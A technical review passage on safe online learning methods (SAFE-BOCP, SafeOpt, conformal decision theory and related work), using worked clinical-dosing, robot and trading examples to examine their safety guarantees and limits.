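Noise can make an unsafe dose look safe. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as a violation if the measured margin is below a positive threshold ω. It sets ω high enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, every unsafe trial is counted. The true violation rate is then at most α with the same probability.

For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the probability that noise exceeds ω must be at most 0.42% per trial. If the noise is normally distributed, ω is about 2.6 standard deviations, so many safe doses with small margins will count as violations and make the clinic more cautious than necessary.

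The clinic also has to know how often large errors occur. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from independent samples of the noise, but the estimate needs many samples when large errors are rare. Their bound requires at least 65,000 samples to set the threshold for 25 trials with at most a 10% chance that the estimate fails.

### SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP compared

In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave both SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP either the right kernel or one with h nine times too low. The table shows results for noiseless margins, averaged over 1,000 runs. The optimality ratio is the benefit of the recommended choice divided by the highest benefit of any safe choice. SafeOpt always aims for zero violations, so the target applies only to SAFE-BOCP.

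| Setting | SafeOpt | SAFE-BOCP |
|---|---|---|
| Right kernel and valid B, 20 trials, 10% target | No violations, ratio about 83% | Below target, ratio 84.5% |
| Wrong kernel, 20 trials, 10% target | Above 10%, with a higher ratio than SAFE-BOCP | Below target, ratio about 87.5% |
| Wrong kernel, 50 trials, 30% target | Above 30% for much of the run, ratio 94.5% by trial 25 | Below target throughout, ratio 97.5% by trial 20 |

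When its assumptions hold, SafeOpt is clearly preferable for a clinic, because it gives up 1.5 percentage points of benefit and harms nobody.

They also tested film recommendations for ten users, counting any film a user rated below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations because its assumptions did not match people's tastes, while SAFE-BOCP kept to each target rate over 100 recommendations. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because noise increases its β.

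The theorems for SAFE-BOCP concern only safety. A learner that gave every patient the first known safe dose would also meet their guarantees, and SAFE-BOCP lacks a regret bound showing that it does better.

### Adjusting caution directly

In SAFE-BOCP, conformal prediction changes an interval, and the interval determines which doses are allowed. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the interval and adjust the decision itself. A number λ orders the possible decisions from cautious to aggressive. In the clinic, λ could be the dose. After each decision, the learner sees a loss l_t between 0 and 1 and updates

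λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − l_t),

where ε is the permitted average loss. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, a patient without side effects raises λ by 0.0025, and a patient with the maximum loss lowers it by 0.0475.

The update needs only the loss of the decision the learner made, so bandit feedback is enough. To choose among many drugs, the clinic could predict the benefit and harm of each, and give the one with the highest predicted benefit among those whose predicted harm is at most λ_t.

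The guarantee requires the controller to be *eventually safe*. This means that there are a value λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most some ε_safe, which must not exceed ε. K allows for decisions that take time to work, such as a robot's change of course. (The published definition mentions only the first K rounds, but the proof needs the condition for any K consecutive rounds.)

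As with ACI, adding up the updates gives

average loss = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1}) / (ηt),

so the average can be far above ε only if λ has fallen a long way. But λ cannot fall below λ_safe − Kη. A single update lowers it by less than η, so to get that low it would have to spend the previous K rounds below λ_safe. The average loss over those rounds would be at most ε, and λ would end them no lower than it began. Hence, if λ_1 is at least λ_safe − η,

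average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

for every t from K onwards.

Suppose λ_1 − λ_safe = 0.5, K = 10 and η = 0.05. The numerator is 0.5/0.05 + 10 = 20, so after 1,000 rounds the average loss exceeds ε by at most 0.02. With ε = 0.05, at most 70 of 1,000 patients can suffer the maximum loss.

### How strict "eventually safe" is

The condition must hold for every possible sequence of patients, which is hard for a drug to satisfy. Suppose the loss is 1 for a patient with side effects and 0 otherwise. With K = 10 and ε = 0.05, the average loss over ten patients must be at most 5%, so λ_safe must harm none of them. If even the lowest dose harms 2% of patients at random, ten could in principle suffer side effects in a row, so the controller is not eventually safe for any K, and the clinic would need a probabilistic argument instead.

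If every available decision has a loss of 0.08, the update keeps lowering λ forever, but the average loss stays at 0.08. This cannot happen with prediction sets, because the set of all outcomes always contains the true one. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that other kinds of decisions may have no safe option, and that finding one takes knowledge of the field.

They also describe a version for past data that uses conformal risk control to choose λ once. This version needs data on what the loss would have been at other values of λ, which a clinic that gave each patient one dose does not have.

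### Tests on robots and trading

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy junction, with the pedestrians' movements taken from a real video. λ set how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The comparison method used ACI to put prediction sets around pedestrians and steered the robot around those sets.

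| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| ACI, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

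With a large enough step size, the controller was faster than ACI and had no collisions. It responded only to people in the robot's way, while ACI enlarged its sets after any wrong prediction, even for pedestrians far away. But the guarantee concerns the average distance, and all the planners met that target, including those that collided. The lack of collisions therefore does not follow from the theorem and is an experimental result from one video.

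In a manufacturing simulation, λ was the speed of a conveyor belt, and a robot was allowed to miss at most 5% of the items. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, the controller did as well as a method given the ideal speed in advance. Under the simulation's formulas, the ideal speed gives about 4.75 successful grasps per round, while full speed gives 8 but with 20% failures. A UCB rule that maximised successful grasps without accounting for the limit achieved more of them but broke the limit.

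In the trading test, the controller kept the sum of its simulated hourly losses, without subtracting gains from winning hours, within 25% a year. With the simulation's volatility, holding the stock throughout would produce losses of about 330% a year by the same measure, so the controller had to stay out of the market most of the time. It earned good returns when its forecasts were slightly informative, though less than a strategy that traded on every forecast.

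Lekeufack and colleagues state that their theory offers no guarantee on utility. As with SAFE-BOCP, a learner could satisfy the bound by always choosing the safest option.

### Safety compared with the usual treatment

Clinics often judge a new treatment against the standard of care, which is the treatment patients would otherwise get. The constraint then involves a counterfactual outcome, which the clinic never sees. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, a preprint from July 2026, fill in the missing outcome with a conformal upper bound. Their margin is

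q = outcome on the new treatment − upper bound for the standard treatment + ω,

where ω is now the shortfall that the clinic tolerates. The upper bound comes from split conformal prediction on earlier patients who got the standard treatment, and it is too low with probability at most ε. SAFE-BOCP then uses this margin as if the clinic had measured it. If the margin leaves no room to explore, the patient gets the standard treatment, which counts as safe by definition.

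Suppose a model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 9 points, with a 99% upper bound of 14. If the new drug lowers it by 12, the trial counts as a violation with ω = 0 but passes with ω = 3. The upper bound must allow for variation between patients, so a new drug that is better on average can often fail this test, and the clinic will keep returning to the standard drug.

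A true violation can occur in two ways. The method may count the trial as a violation, which SAFE-BOCP allows at a rate of up to α′, or the upper bound may be too low and hide the violation. Avery and colleagues combine the two rates as

α′ + ε(1 − α′).

Two rates of 0.05 combine to give a total of 0.0975. If ε = 0.01, the online part must stay below about 0.04 to keep the total within 0.05. If the clinic compares the new drug with four standard treatments at ε = 0.01 each, only about 0.01 remains for the online part.

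The formula subtracts the overlap between the two events as if they were independent, but the upper bound may fail more often in the trials that pass. Adding the rates avoids this assumption and gives 0.10 instead of 0.0975. The theorem also states a probability of at least 1−α for each trial separately, but SAFE-BOCP controls only the share of violations over the whole run. The argument therefore supports a limit on the expected violation rate over all trials.

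In experiments with film ratings and a simulated chemical reaction, flagged violations stayed within the 10% limit, and only a few were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the limit. When past patients differ from current ones, the method reweights the old records, and coverage fails if the weights are wrong. The theorem covers only safety and gives no regret bound. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

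### Choosing by the worst outcome in the set

A prediction set can also guide a choice directly through the *max–min rule*, which picks the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad. Choosing by the lower endpoint is one case of this rule. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask which kind of decision-maker should use prediction sets this way.

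Consider a patient with a fever and three possible causes. The numbers are invented utilities, where higher is better.

| Action | Viral (85%) | Bacterial (10%) | Autoimmune (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Antibiotics | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 |

A doctor who maximises average utility chooses rest. At α = 0.05, the prediction set can leave out the autoimmune cause. Across the remaining causes, the lowest utility is 0.2 for rest and 0.8 for antibiotics, so the max–min rule chooses antibiotics. The patient's utility is then at least 0.8 with 95% probability. At α = 0.15, the set contains only the viral cause, and the rule chooses rest.

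Kiyani and colleagues study a decision-maker who wants the highest possible average *certificate*, a level that the utility reaches with probability at least 1−α and that may differ between patients. They prove that constructing a suitable prediction set and then applying the max–min rule is optimal for this goal.

The decision-maker loses nothing by working with sets. If a set contains the true cause with probability 1−α, the lowest utility across the causes in it is a valid certificate. Conversely, any policy with a valid certificate defines a set for each patient, containing all causes for which the policy's utility reaches the certificate. These sets have the required coverage, and the max–min rule does at least as well on them as the original policy.

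The best prediction sets depend on utilities as well as probabilities, and thresholding a nonconformity score generally does not produce them. The algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds the sets from any predictive model and keeps the 1−α guarantee in finite samples. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave higher utility at each risk level than several other conformal methods.

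This theory does not cover bandit learning. It assumes that patients come from a fixed distribution and that the clinic can work out the utility of every action once it knows the cause of a fever. The optimality result concerns the average certificate, so it does not bound regret in mean reward. Like the lower endpoint, the certificate does not depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are, so the rule at α = 0.05 would choose antibiotics even if they killed every autoimmune patient.

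### Clustered and irreversible harm

A limit on the average allows many violations in a row. In the earlier example with λ_1 − λ_safe = 0.5, suppose 400 patients have no side effects, so λ rises by 1.0 to 1.5 above λ_safe. If a contaminated batch then makes every dose above λ_safe harmful, 32 patients are harmed before the controller brings λ back down to λ_safe. The average loss after 432 patients is 7.4%, which is within the bound of 9.6%. SAFE-BOCP also allows more violations after a run of safe trials. In the example with 100 patients, 50 safe trials would allow six violations in a row before the method returned to known safe doses.

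Guarantees about long-run averages also assume that the learner keeps running. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues note in *Conformal Policy Control* (ICML 2026) that an agent that causes harm may have to go offline. If the clinic stops the trial after one death, there will be no later safe rounds to bring the average down.

A stricter safety target requires more calibration data. Suppose a clinic wants a 95% chance of treating 1,000 patients without a single death. If deaths are independent, the risk per patient must be below about 1 in 19,500. At that level, split conformal prediction needs about 19,500 calibration records before it can return a finite interval.

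The controller of Lekeufack and colleagues can use a target of ε = 0 if there is a decision with no loss. Then λ can only fall, and the total loss in the example is at most 20 over any number of rounds. This limits harm, but up to 20 patients could still die before the learner becomes cautious enough.

A learner that assumes nothing about q cannot rule out that the first untried dose is unsafe. To guarantee no violations, a learner must either make assumptions about q, as SafeOpt does, or use only doses already known to be safe.

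### Harm of different severity

A violation rate counts a headache and a death equally. The controller can instead use a graded loss, such as 0.05 for a headache and 1 for a death. With ε = 0.01 and the same settings as before, the total loss after 1,000 patients is bounded by 30, which allows 600 headaches or 30 deaths. A clinic that does not accept one death as equivalent to 20 headaches needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

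The choice of scale also matters, because the loss must have a maximum. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, use the same update for a robot among moving pedestrians. Their loss measures how much more permissive the robot's safety constraint was than it should have been. One function they suggest turns a gap of 1 into a loss of 0.25 and a gap of 10 into a loss of 0.47, so an error ten times as large counts less than twice as much. The loss is negative when the robot is too cautious, so long periods of excessive caution can offset a dangerous error in the average.

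### Late and missing feedback

The updates work only if the learner finds out about harm. In Huriot and Sibai's setting, the robot learns the pedestrians' true paths at the end of each period, so λ is always one period behind. Side effects can take much longer to appear. If they take 30 days and the clinic treats two patients a day, 60 more patients get the drug before the first harm changes λ.

Missing reports are worse, because the update counts them as successes. If half of all harmed patients never return to the clinic, a recorded harm rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. The clinic could correct the average by weighting each report by the inverse of its probability, as propensity weighting does for actions, but it would have to know how likely harmed patients are to report.

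### Abstaining and its limits

When a learner is too uncertain, it can abstain and leave the decision to a doctor or use a standard treatment. The fallback in SAFE-BOCP is a form of abstention. Abstaining protects patients only if the fallback is safe, and in some settings no option is. In the junction test, robots that stopped because their prediction sets blocked every path were sometimes hit by pedestrians.

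*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that switches from a task policy to a backup policy when a learned estimate of safety gets too low. The share of all steps in which the task policy's actions violate the safety threshold is at most α, plus a term that shrinks to zero over time. The backup policy is expected to be safer, but the method does not certify it. The threshold applies to the learned estimate, so an error in the estimate can hide a real danger.

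Prinster and colleagues start from a policy that the user already knows to be safe enough, and limit how far a new policy departs from it. Suppose the safe policy gives a new drug to 5% of patients and the old drug to the rest, while an optimised policy would give the new drug to 80%. The new drug harms 10% of the patients who take it and the old one harms 2%. If the clinic accepts harm to at most 5% of patients overall, it could give the new drug to at most 37.5% of them, since 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%.

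The clinic does not know these harm rates, so the method estimates them by reweighting the safe policy's records. It starts from the safe policy and moves step by step towards the optimised one, requiring every mixture up to the chosen one to pass the safety check, with an allowance for the limited data. If it instead picked the most aggressive mixture that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated. The stepwise check controls the expected loss starting with the first deployment, rather than only after the learner has caused harm.

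The method needs enough records from the safe policy and an environment that does not change. Its guarantee applies to expected loss, which is an average, and does not cover reward. In Prinster and colleagues' experiments on designing biological molecules, however, moderate risk limits led to better designs than weaker limits because the learner wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.
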